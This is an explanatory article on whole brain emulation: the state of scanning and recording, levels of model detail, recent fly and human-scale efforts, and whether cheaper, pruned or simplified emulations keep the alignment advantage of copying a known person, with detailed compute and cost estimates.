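# Whether cheaper, simplified brain emulations keep the alignment advantage of human minds

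## What is a brain emulation, and how much of the brain must it copy?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain, scan it in very fine detail, and build software from the scan. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or produced a complete, validated emulation of any other animal's. Evidence about the requirements comes from computational neuroscience in worms, flies, fish and mice, and from engineering estimates that extrapolate to people.

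Part of the interest in emulation comes from AI safety. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts on human values. Developers try to produce it in today's AI through training, but an emulation copied from a person might have that person's values from the start. The emulation's alignment advantage is the extra confidence in its alignment that this would justify, compared with a trained AI of similar ability. Max Schons, a physician who led a 2025 review of the field, took up the subject hoping emulations would have this advantage. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he writes that the speed of AI development has made him less certain.

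Any alignment advantage that an emulation keeps from human minds depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original in neural activity, behaviour, learning and values. An emulation can match well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, accurately reproducing a few seconds of neural firing is weak evidence that an emulation will behave like the original after a year of new experience.

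### Emulation, simulation and brain-inspired AI

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that lets a laptop run an old console's games reproduces the console's processor and memory, so it can also run games that its programmer never tried. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applies the idea to brains. Its strict definition treats a brain as a state x that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if its internal rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

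An emulation of a real brain probably cannot meet the strict version. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two nearly identical copies would diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave in a way that the original brain might have.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The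 diary model is a simulation, and its good behaviour on familiar questions is weak evidence that it would behave well on unfamiliar ones.

Brain-inspired AI is even further from brain emulation. Neuromorphic AI uses principles or parts taken from the brain, while ordinary artificial neural networks use little more than the idea of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Schons compares large language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Brain-inspired systems may be very capable, but they don't copy a particular person, so there is no original to compare them with.

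### Scanning a brain and finding its rules

Building an emulation involves reading the wiring and chemistry of a brain and finding the rules by which its neurons work. These two tasks are largely separate.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Schons estimates that it would have to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars.

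Electron microscopes also miss most of the chemistry, including the receptors and ion channels that help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a cell fires. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and lets researchers label specific proteins at the same time.

To run an emulation, builders need rules for how neurons behave as well as a map of their wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that builders need to know only the brain's parts and their local rules, not how the whole produces thought. The evidence for those rules comes mostly from recordings of living tissue, and recording is much further behind than mapping. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best results cover about 80% of the larval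 zebrafish brain and half of the worm's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect whole-brain recording in mammals to be possible for the foreseeable future. They propose instead to learn how to predict function from structure in small animals, then apply that to larger brains.

The rules divide by timescale. Forward dynamics are the rules by which neurons respond to input over milliseconds to seconds. They determine whether a cell fires in response to incoming signals and how a synapse briefly strengthens or weakens under rapid use. Update rules govern how synapses and neurons change over minutes to years. Lasting changes in synaptic strength develop over minutes to hours, while connections can take days or longer to form or disappear. Learning and long-term memory depend on these slower changes.

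Modellers can check forward dynamics against a short recording. Update rules are much harder to establish, partly because a destructive scan can be done only once on each brain, so modellers can't map every synapse and then map them again a week later to see what changed.

A model that has forward dynamics but no update rules is a frozen emulation. It resembles a trained language model, whose weights developers normally fix before release. But training fits a language model to work with fixed weights, and the model follows a conversation by reprocessing the earlier text. A living brain never reaches such a finished state, because its synapses keep changing while it works. A frozen emulation of a person might answer a question sensibly but keep no lasting memory of doing so. No one knows how long its behaviour would stay normal.

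Researchers disagree on whether a frozen model counts as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the review, lists minimum criteria: nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, neuron models that at least represent each neuron as a single point without shape, and timing fine enough to capture individual spikes. The list does not include learning, but Schons, writing alone, counts activity-driven changes in wiring as essential, along with hormones and some non-neuronal cells. He knows of no existing model that has all the essentials.

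### Eleven levels of detail

A modeller also has to decide how finely to represent each part. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from the neuroscientist John Fiala, that runs from whole functional modules down to quantum physics. The right-hand column gives their estimate of the floating-point operations per second needed to emulate a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
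|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Each region as one module, linked to others | No estimate |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual firing and changing synaptic states | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each cell | 10²² |
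| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins assemble | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where they sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

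These figures are rough, and Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable". The electrophysiology figure, for example, multiplies about 10¹⁵ compartments by a thousand operations each and ten thousand time steps per second. Even so, the choice of level greatly affects how much computation an emulation needs. Moving from spiking networks to electrophysiology multiplies it by ten thousand, and moving on to the metabolome multiplies it by another thousand.

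A modeller can safely stop at a given level only if there is what physicists call scale separation, meaning that small-scale events do not disturb large-scale ones. An engineer can predict what a computer will calculate from its logic operations, without tracking electrons. Turbulent fluids have no comparable level below which detail can be ignored. Emulation relies on the brain having such a cut-off somewhere above the atomic scale, perhaps at the synapse, where a simple description of signal strength might replace the detailed chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no workable cut-off.

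The best-known estimate of the level required comes from an informal poll at their 2007 workshop in Oxford. Most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and other participants said at least level 5. The poll reflects the judgement of a small group of experts, and eighteen years later Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as open and strictly empirical.

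Sandberg and Bostrom also expected the amount of detail in emulations to change with experience. Early emulations might include unnecessary detail because nobody would yet know what was safe to drop, and mature ones could run on less. On this view, simplification is a normal stage in the technology's development. Judging what is safe to drop is hard, because a modeller who checks only for coherent behaviour could discard something that mattered to character.

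### A human brain or a particular person's

Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria distinguish between emulating a human brain in general and emulating a specific person's brain. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, so a model that cannot learn does not qualify. An individual emulation produces activity characteristic of one particular brain and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills.

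The distinction matters a lot for alignment, since someone who trusts an emulation because they know the person it came from needs the individual kind. A generic emulation, assembled from many people's data, would have human machinery but not the history of any known person. The individual criterion only requires the emulation to be more similar to its original than to any other brain, so a copy could meet it while differing from the original in ways that friends would notice. Sandberg and Bostrom also list higher criteria, such as consciousness and continued personal identity, but set them aside as poorly understood.

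### From worms to people

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its connectome since 1986. Models of the worm now reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body, but no one has built a convincing emulation, largely because researchers lack data on what each neuron does.

The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and several complete maps of its brain exist. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced the publication of a complete map of the male brain and nerve cord, which it called the largest brain map to date. Models built on the earlier female map can predict some circuit responses in feeding and grooming.

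Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made the boldest claim about the fly. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, paused to groom and began to eat. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive (Andregg, 2026) claimed 91% "behavior accuracy" from four components: the connection map, synapse counts as connection strengths, a guide to which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple neuron model that adds up inputs and fires at a threshold.

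The company explained the mechanism two days later in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, which runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate fly movement, move the legs. Eon states that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It also states that its staff chose the brain-body mappings by hand and that the visual activity has little influence on behaviour. The post does not include the 91% figure or a way of measuring it.

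Critics concentrated on those controllers. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) credits Eon with useful engineering, but argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon's model lacks the roughly 15,000 nerve-cord neurons that coordinate a real fly's legs. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that an emulation should be tested by whether its internal activity corresponds to the animal's, which task performance cannot establish. Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees, but by that standard almost any model with some real wiring would count as a partial upload.

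Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team made the point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Reviewers at the journal eLife welcomed the warning but wanted controls with random or shuffled wiring. Two of them noted that worm circuits also generate rhythms, which might have helped the fly walk. The experiment also didn't replicate Eon's system exactly. *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, an article in The Transmitter, reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join brain and body, but Eon describes hand-chosen mappings and controllers trained by imitation.

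Still, the main criticism holds even by Eon's own description. Lifelike movement in that video is very weak evidence about the brain model. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 review, which discloses his equity in the company.

No one has yet mapped even the wiring of a whole mouse brain, which has some 70 million neurons. The largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports an estimate that mapping the whole brain will take another 10 to 15 years. Schons thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million if expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and automated proofreading all work as hoped.

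Work on emulating human brains is still at the stage of feasibility tests. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of biological time and ran at 1/120th of real speed. According to Schons, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and cut the synapses to about 600 per neuron, five to ten times too few. The run showed that computers can handle a simulation of this scale, but it did not copy anyone's brain.

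Sandberg and Bostrom predicted in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological detail is enough, and they expected computing power and funding for scanning to be the main constraints. Schons gives a similar date but sees biological data as the bottleneck. He thinks researchers could emulate a brain of under a million neurons in three to eight years. If they succeed, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He cautions that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The human estimate is for a generic brain built from many people's data. He considers emulating a particular person, with their memories and personality, a further and more speculative step.

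## Why might an emulated human be trusted more than a trained AI?

Schons regards copying a particular person as a further and more speculative step, but most of the safety argument for emulation depends on it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some known person has acceptable values.
2. An emulation of that person copies whatever in the brain produces those values.
3. The emulation keeps those values in its new situation, as software.
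4. So people can trust the emulation with more than they could trust a trained AI of equal ability.

The conclusion also depends on how far people can trust the trained AI, which the premises don't address. No emulated person exists, so the case for and against the premises rests on argument rather than observation.

### Who makes the case

Anna Salamon gave an early version of the argument for trusting emulations more in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) She argued that values differ starkly even between animal species, and that the range of values an AI might have seems much larger. Designing a powerful AI that would want to keep people around is therefore hard. We know more about what to expect from emulations because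 they start with human values. She added that starting with human values also has downsides, which she illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers.

Salamon saw emulation as a way to build safe AI, since emulated researchers could design AGI themselves. If a project four years ahead of its rivals could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, its emulated researchers would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety.

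The non-profit Foresight Institute has since held workshops on the idea. Its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, describes emulation as a way to create software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The report later makes the weaker claim that emulations are "potentially easier to align" than AGI, which implies that aligning them would still take work beyond copying the brain.

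Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that one working group at the following year's workshop in Berkeley hoped for entities that were "aligned by default" and had superhuman capabilities. Those capabilities would weaken the case for default alignment, because a person's good record is evidence about someone with ordinary human abilities. At the same workshop, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued more carefully that a successful emulation should have the same values as a biological human, so nobody would need to specify its values at the start. She treated later drift in those values as a separate problem.

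David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, presented the most concrete plan at the 2023 workshop. He proposed using expansion microscopy and AI to produce human "uploads", another name for emulations of particular people, possibly before 2040. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a dialogue about the plan between Dalrymple, Sandberg, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart and an organiser. The organiser says the plan is appealing because alignment researchers could work faster as uploads, and because an upload might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. In a comment below the dialogue, Dalrymple writes that he no longer pursues uploading. He thought uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and he doubted that even solving this would be enough to save the world.

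Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be, "in a sense", an aligned or mostly aligned AGI. It objects to the partial results that researchers would produce along the way, which AI developers could use to build something dangerous first.

### Trust by origin and trust by testing

Someone might trust an emulation because its makers copied it from a known person (trust by origin) or because of how it behaved when people examined it (trust by testing).

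Trust by origin relies on evidence from before the emulation existed. Friends and colleagues may have watched the original for decades, through illness, bereavement and quarrels over money, conditions no laboratory could reproduce. If the emulation works by the same mechanisms, their evidence applies to it too. One speaker in the moonshot dialogue argues that researchers with data on everything physical that determines how a brain processes information can predict its behaviour deductively, from its structure, while those with only examples of its behaviour or activity have to predict inductively, by assuming that new cases will resemble old ones. A network trained on such examples may generalise wrongly in situations its training did not cover.

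Trust in a trained AI system has to rest almost entirely on testing. Its developers' choice of training data and method gives some evidence of how it will behave, but the system is not copied from a person whose past conduct would count in its favour.

An emulation could also earn trust by testing. Salamon pointed out that researchers could test an emulated person repeatedly, restarting them from the beginning each time. This would improve on testing a living person, who remembers earlier interviews, but not on testing a language model, which developers can restart in the same way. Most of the alignment advantage must therefore come from trust by origin.

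To see how fragile that is, suppose a retired judge has a long reputation for honesty, and someone offers three systems based on her.

An emulated human might be trusted more than a trained AI if it copies a person whose reputation is known. A strictly exact copy is probably out of reach, but under Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, the copy's errors would be smaller than the noise in the person's own brain. The copy would then act as she might have acted on another day, so her reputation would be about as good a guide to its behavior as to hers.

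Another is the same copy with 1% of its synapses changed, which is about 1.7 trillion of the roughly 170 trillion in a human brain. Small, scattered changes might be no worse than the normal turnover in a living brain, but changes concentrated in one place could be disastrous. A commenter on the moonshot dialogue similarly argues that losing 1% of a person's neurons could destroy the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, and leave them looking brain-dead, while much larger scattered losses can go unnoticed. The judge's reputation doesn't help distinguish these cases. Anyone who still wants to trust the copy because of her also needs evidence, from neuroscience or from tests, that this particular change left her values alone.

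The last system is a language model trained on her diaries, like the example in the 2025 review. It might reproduce her views on fairness almost word for word, but it shares none of the brain mechanisms that produced them. Her honesty is therefore weak evidence that the model will be honest in situations she never wrote about, and a cautious user would test the model like any other trained AI.

The dialogue calls systems that look and behave like people but work differently "humanish". One speaker thinks researchers could expose them by checking whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as they would in a living brain. That check could work on the altered copy, which has simulated neurons to compare with real ones, but not on the diary model, which has none.

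Once a developer has pruned or coarsened a brain emulation, its human origin alone is no longer enough reason to trust it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* applies similar reasoning to projects that use machine learning to fill in parts of the brain they can't measure, and concludes that doing so "degrades its safety case". Training signals for usefulness are much easier to find than training signals for being human, so the machine-learned parts are likely to increase the emulation's abilities faster than its likeness to a human. The resulting emulation might behave just like a person for thirty seconds, then slowly diverge as it learned by rules that no human brain uses.

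Pruning removes parts of the emulation without adding foreign ones, but it leaves the same gap in the justification for trust, because someone has to show that the missing parts didn't matter. How much trust remains justified depends on how well they can show this. A small change with well-understood effects might reduce it very little.

### Objections that apply even to a perfect copy

Damon Binder questions the whole approach in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026). He lists four properties that might distinguish an emulation from an AI built from scratch: a specific person's identity and expertise, human values by construction, known limits on its thinking, and social or political acceptance. He quickly dismisses the last two, because engineers could more easily design limits into an AI than get them by copying a brain, and an institution that wants a human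 overseer can appoint a living person with AI tools. He doubts that identity and values justify much extra trust.

One problem is choosing whom to emulate. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, notes in its profile of emulation that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. A project could choose its candidate carefully, but scanning destroys the brain, so the candidate must agree to die, at least temporarily. One commenter on the moonshot dialogue expected volunteers to be deeply atypical and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others replied that sane people have joined expeditions and missions with terrible odds, and that people with a terminal illness have little to lose. Some decent volunteers would probably come forward, but the pool would still be small, so the project couldn't be very selective about character.

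Even a good person does not represent everyone. Binder points out that if people's values vary enough, a project would have to scan many people to get a fair sample.

A harder problem is the emulation's new situation. Perfect fidelity means that the copy responds as the original would in the same circumstances, but no human has ever been in those circumstances. The judge was honest in a world with colleagues, appeal courts and a retirement age. Her emulation might find itself without a body, alongside copies of itself, and with far more power than she ever had. If she had weaknesses that only such power would bring out, a faithful copy would have them too. Binder finds it far from obvious that even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy there. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded person as both very powerful and disconnected from humanity,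 but judges the risk probably worth taking given the danger from AGI. So the two disagree less about human nature than about the alternative. (Whether values would also drift over a long running time is a separate question.)

Good values don't guarantee good judgement, either. Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about whether a community of ordinary alignment researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years. One thought it could, while another guessed that it would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and kill everyone. An emulated researcher might sincerely want a safe outcome and still approve a flawed design.

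Even a wise and honest emulation could be stolen and misused. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risks depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owners of computing power can protect it, but is more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily take it. Trusting an emulation because of its origin offers no protection against theft. A thief could keep restarting the judge's emulation from a saved state until it agreed to help, and it would still be a faithful copy of the judge.

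Eckersley and Sandberg also think the danger depends on the order of the research. They say emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual, and they tentatively favour open research. Critics of emulation research reach nearly the opposite conclusion about openness, because published partial results could speed up AI. 80,000 Hours adds that an early emulation might not remove the danger from other AI, in which case humanity would have to survive two risky transitions. These arguments are about whether to develop emulation, so someone could accept them all and still trust a finished emulation more than a trained AI.

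### How far can people trust the AI?

80,000 Hours, drawing on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argues that emulations could be easier to understand than trained AI because people have so much experience of human minds. Binder argues nearly the opposite, that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. Binder also argues that by the time emulations arrive, developers will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI.

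An emulation is software, so its operators could record every simulated neuron, much as AI researchers can record every unit in a language model. That access would not be enough, because they would also need to know what the recordings meant. People's long experience with other people helps them notice when someone is confused, frightened or unwell, but it is mostly experience of outward behaviour, and good liars can still fool them. Binder's point about effort seems stronger. He expects emulations to come after AGI, by which time AI researchers would have had years of practice on their own systems and none on emulated people.

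He also argues that language models already contain a rich model of human values because they learn from a large amount of human writing. That may reduce the need to study an emulation. It is a much weaker reason to trust language models, since a system can accurately predict what people would approve of and still do something else.

As a made-up example, suppose someone is 90% confident that the original person has acceptable values, 90% confident that the emulation would copy those values, and 90% confident that the copied values would survive the new situation. Multiplying these gives about 73% confidence in the emulation. If the same person has 50% confidence in a trained AI, the emulation has an alignment advantage of about 23 percentage points. If they have 80% confidence in the AI, the emulation is about 7 points worse. Binder guesses there is a 10% chance that copies of trusted people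 would offer a safety benefit that isn't available more cheaply.

By the same calculation, if simplifying the emulation by pruning cut confidence in the copying step from 90% to 60%, overall confidence would fall to about 49%. The emulation would then have no advantage over the less trusted AI.

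## Which savings leave the emulated mind unchanged, and which alter it?

Besides pruning, developers can make an emulation cheaper by writing better software that computes the same model with less work. They would presumably try this first because it risks little. Whether they would then cut the model itself would depend on how much the emulation still cost. The evidence consists of engineering estimates.

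### What the reference model includes

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate how much computation two simplified models of the human brain require. In the less demanding model, each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, loses some of the total between signals, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Simulating one millisecond of such a neuron takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations, but the neuron has no ion channels or branches.

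The more detailed model is the reference for the estimates below. It divides each neuron into five compartments, so the voltage in a branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each synapse has a pool of resources that runs down with use and then recovers. The model therefore reproduces the brief strengthening and weakening of synapses that are part of the forward dynamics.

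Even this model omits long-term plasticity, which makes it a frozen emulation. It also omits glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs. A program that computed the reference model perfectly would also reproduce its errors, so an emulation can be a poor copy of the person even when a saving leaves the model unchanged.

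The reference model has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and it advances in 10,000 steps per simulated second. Binder's appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* breaks down the cost of running it in real time, using figures from the 2025 review's data repository:

- **Neurons:** 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 3.45 × 10⁶ operations per second each ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷
- **Synapses:** 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8.0 × 10⁴ operations per second each ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

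Emulating one neuron takes about as much computing resources as emulating 43 synapses, but there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron, so synapses account for 98% of the total. These figures don't include scanning the brain or fitting the model to data.

### From a million processors to ten thousand

Binder then estimates how far developers could reduce this cost. He calls the estimates rough and says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the appendices. Readers can check the arithmetic, but several of the inputs are guesses.

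Binder measures hardware in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and he assumes that renting one costs $2 an hour. The reference model would need about 209,000 of them for its arithmetic alone. On his figures, xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100s, could do only about half of that arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues had suggested that Colossus was powerful enough, but they used the chips' peak speed for multiplying dense grids of numbers. Brain simulation is too sparse and irregular to use the circuits that reach that speed.

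Moving the data would be an even bigger problem. Each synapse takes up 16 bytes, and a simple program would read every synapse at every step, so it would have to move 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) per second. Allowing for this, Binder estimates that the simple program would need 400,000 to a million processors.

Binder next adds the long-term plasticity that the reference model leaves out. Most plasticity rules need little computation. Under one common rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed, so the program needs to update synapses only when neurons fire. Slower processes need updating once a second or less often. The main exception is calcium, whose level in each synapse changes continuously. Binder's central estimate is that plasticity doubles the computation to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and the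 memory to about 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes). These figures assume the simplified rules that modellers use today. Learning could require far more computation if the brain's real rules depend on the detailed chemistry of proteins.

An emulation can save computation by updating each synapse only when a spike arrives. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so a given synapse receives no spike at more than 99.9% of time steps. Between spikes, its state decays along a known curve, so a program can wait for the next spike and then work out the current state in a single calculation. At one spike per second, a program that updates every synapse at every time step performs 80,000 operations a second on each synapse, while this "event-driven" one performs about 100.

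That cuts the computation for synapses 800-fold, but the total falls only about 44-fold, because the neurons still have to update at every step. Binder expects the real gain to be between 10 and 50 times. Graphics processors are slow at fetching scattered data, and tens of thousands of them would have to exchange messages about spikes. The published benchmarks he found cover only single processors, so the overhead from those messages is his biggest unknown.

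Event-driven updating also cuts the flow of data to about 11 petabytes per second, some 2,500 times less. The limit is then memory capacity, since every synapse has to be stored even while idle. Five petabytes would fill the memory of about 60,000 H100s.

**Halving the precision.** Programs usually store each of these numbers in 32 bits. Using 16 bits doubles the speed of the arithmetic, but it saves less memory, because the part of each record that says which neurons the synapse connects has to stay at full length. Binder estimates that memory would fall to 3.5 petabytes, which fits on roughly 40,000 processors at a cost of $80,000 an hour. (His table says the arithmetic would need only 5,000 of them, but this appears to count the gain from half precision twice. Counting it once gives nearer 10,000, which is still well below what memory requires.)

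A minority of synapses are very strong, and many are weak. Binder suggests pruning the weakest 50–90%, which would cut memory use by a factor of 2 to 10. He notes that nobody has validated this for detailed brain simulations. His central case of 2 petabytes implies deleting about 40% of synapses, and his optimistic case of 1 petabyte implies about 70%.

| Stage | Memory | Main limit | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour |
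|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, simple program | 2.7 PB | Moving data | 400,000–1,000,000 | $0.8–2 million |
| Plasticity added | 5 PB | Moving data | About 1,000,000 | About $2 million |
| Event-driven updating | 5 PB | Memory capacity | 60,000 | $120,000 |
| Half precision | 3.5 PB | Memory capacity | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 PB | Memory capacity | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive pruning | 1 PB | Memory capacity | 10,000 | $20,000 |

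The largest saving in the table, from about $2 million an hour to $120,000, leaves the model's equations almost unchanged. Binder's headline range of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour covers different emulations, and only the $80,000 version keeps all its synapses. The central and optimistic figures assume that synapses can be pruned without harm.

Binder calls pruning the only remaining technique that directly reduces the number of processors. That is true if each processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, like an H100, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288. About 12,000 of those could hold the unpruned model, though each would cost more to rent. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for every synapse. Binder also keeps all the synapses in fast memory, but the program would use each one only about once a second, so slower, cheaper memory might be able to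 hold some of them.

Still, processing power has grown much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator as it stood in 2004, but only 540 times the memory. If that pattern continues, memory will stay expensive relative to computation, and developers will still have a reason to prune.

### Sorting savings by what they change

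Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, distinguish between choices made in building a model and choices made in simulating it. The first kind includes the number of compartments and whether to represent glia, and the second includes the length of the time step and the number of bits. The table below extends that distinction to more drastic cuts.

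| Kind of saving | Examples | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation saving | Event-driven updating, processors with more memory | Nothing in the model |
| Reduced precision | 16-bit numbers, longer time steps | How accurately the computer solves the equations |
| Model simplification | Fewer compartments, simpler synapses, pruning, no plasticity, no glia or body | The equations or the wiring |
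| Removal of regions | Leaving out the cerebellum | Which parts of the brain are present |
| Replacement by a trained network | A distilled emulation | The mechanism that produces the behaviour |

**Implementation savings** are the easiest to justify, because developers can run the fast and slow programs from the same starting state and compare them without new evidence about the brain. The two runs may not match spike for spike, because rounding differences grow in a chaotic system, but their overall patterns should agree. Event-driven updating may even be slightly more accurate, since it replaces thousands of small approximate steps with an exact formula. The exception is calcium, which Binder assumes a program could update 100 times a second instead of 10,000. Someone would have to check that approximation.

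Long comparisons with the slow program are also expensive. At about $2 million per simulated hour, an hour-long test might be affordable, but a simulated year would cost over $17 billion. Developers could therefore confirm that a faster program was faithful for an hour much more easily than that it still learned correctly after a year.

**Reduced precision** can change what the emulation does even though the equations stay the same. Linssen and Koene warn that numerical accuracy can have a large effect on network behaviour. If the time step is too long, for instance, neurons can fire in a false synchrony that fades as the step gets shorter. Halving the step typically doubles the computation.

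Rounding is a particular danger for learning. In the usual 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 1 and each experience should add 0.0003. The computer would round every new value back down to 1. After a thousand experiences the strength should be 1.3, but it would still be 1. An emulation with this fault might answer questions normally in a short test but be unable to learn anything gradually.

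Engineers can avoid this by keeping the slowly changing quantities at higher precision, which Binder says would be necessary for some of them. He estimates that keeping all the plasticity data at 32 bits would increase the memory from 3.5 to about 4.5 petabytes. That would require about 56,000 processors and cost about $112,000 an hour, so even the $80,000 figure depends on storing some of the data used for learning at lower precision.

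**Model simplifications** are harder to check, because the simplified program is supposed to give different results from the full one. Someone has to decide which differences matter. Linssen and Koene report that errors grow gradually as modellers merge a neuron's compartments, and that there is no established rule for how many are enough. (Measurements of what such simplifications do to circuits are a separate matter.)

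Pruning saves memory, so it immediately reduces the number of processors needed. Merging compartments saves only computation, which is not the limiting factor in Binder's estimates, so a developer would gain little from it at first. But this assumes that five compartments per neuron are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues say that two to five may be enough in many situations, but that highly detailed models could need hundreds. With 500 compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would need about 230,000 H100s, and simplifying them would become the most valuable saving.

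Developers would have almost as much reason to leave out long-term plasticity as to prune synapses. Leaving it out would reduce the storage for each synapse from about 20 bytes to 10 at half precision, and for the whole emulation to roughly 1.7 petabytes. The emulation would then need about 21,000 processors and cost close to Binder's central case, while keeping every synapse. A company that wanted short answers could run such an emulation for a few minutes at a time and restart it for each customer. Pruning also affects learning, though less obviously, because it removes weak synapses that later experience might have strengthened.

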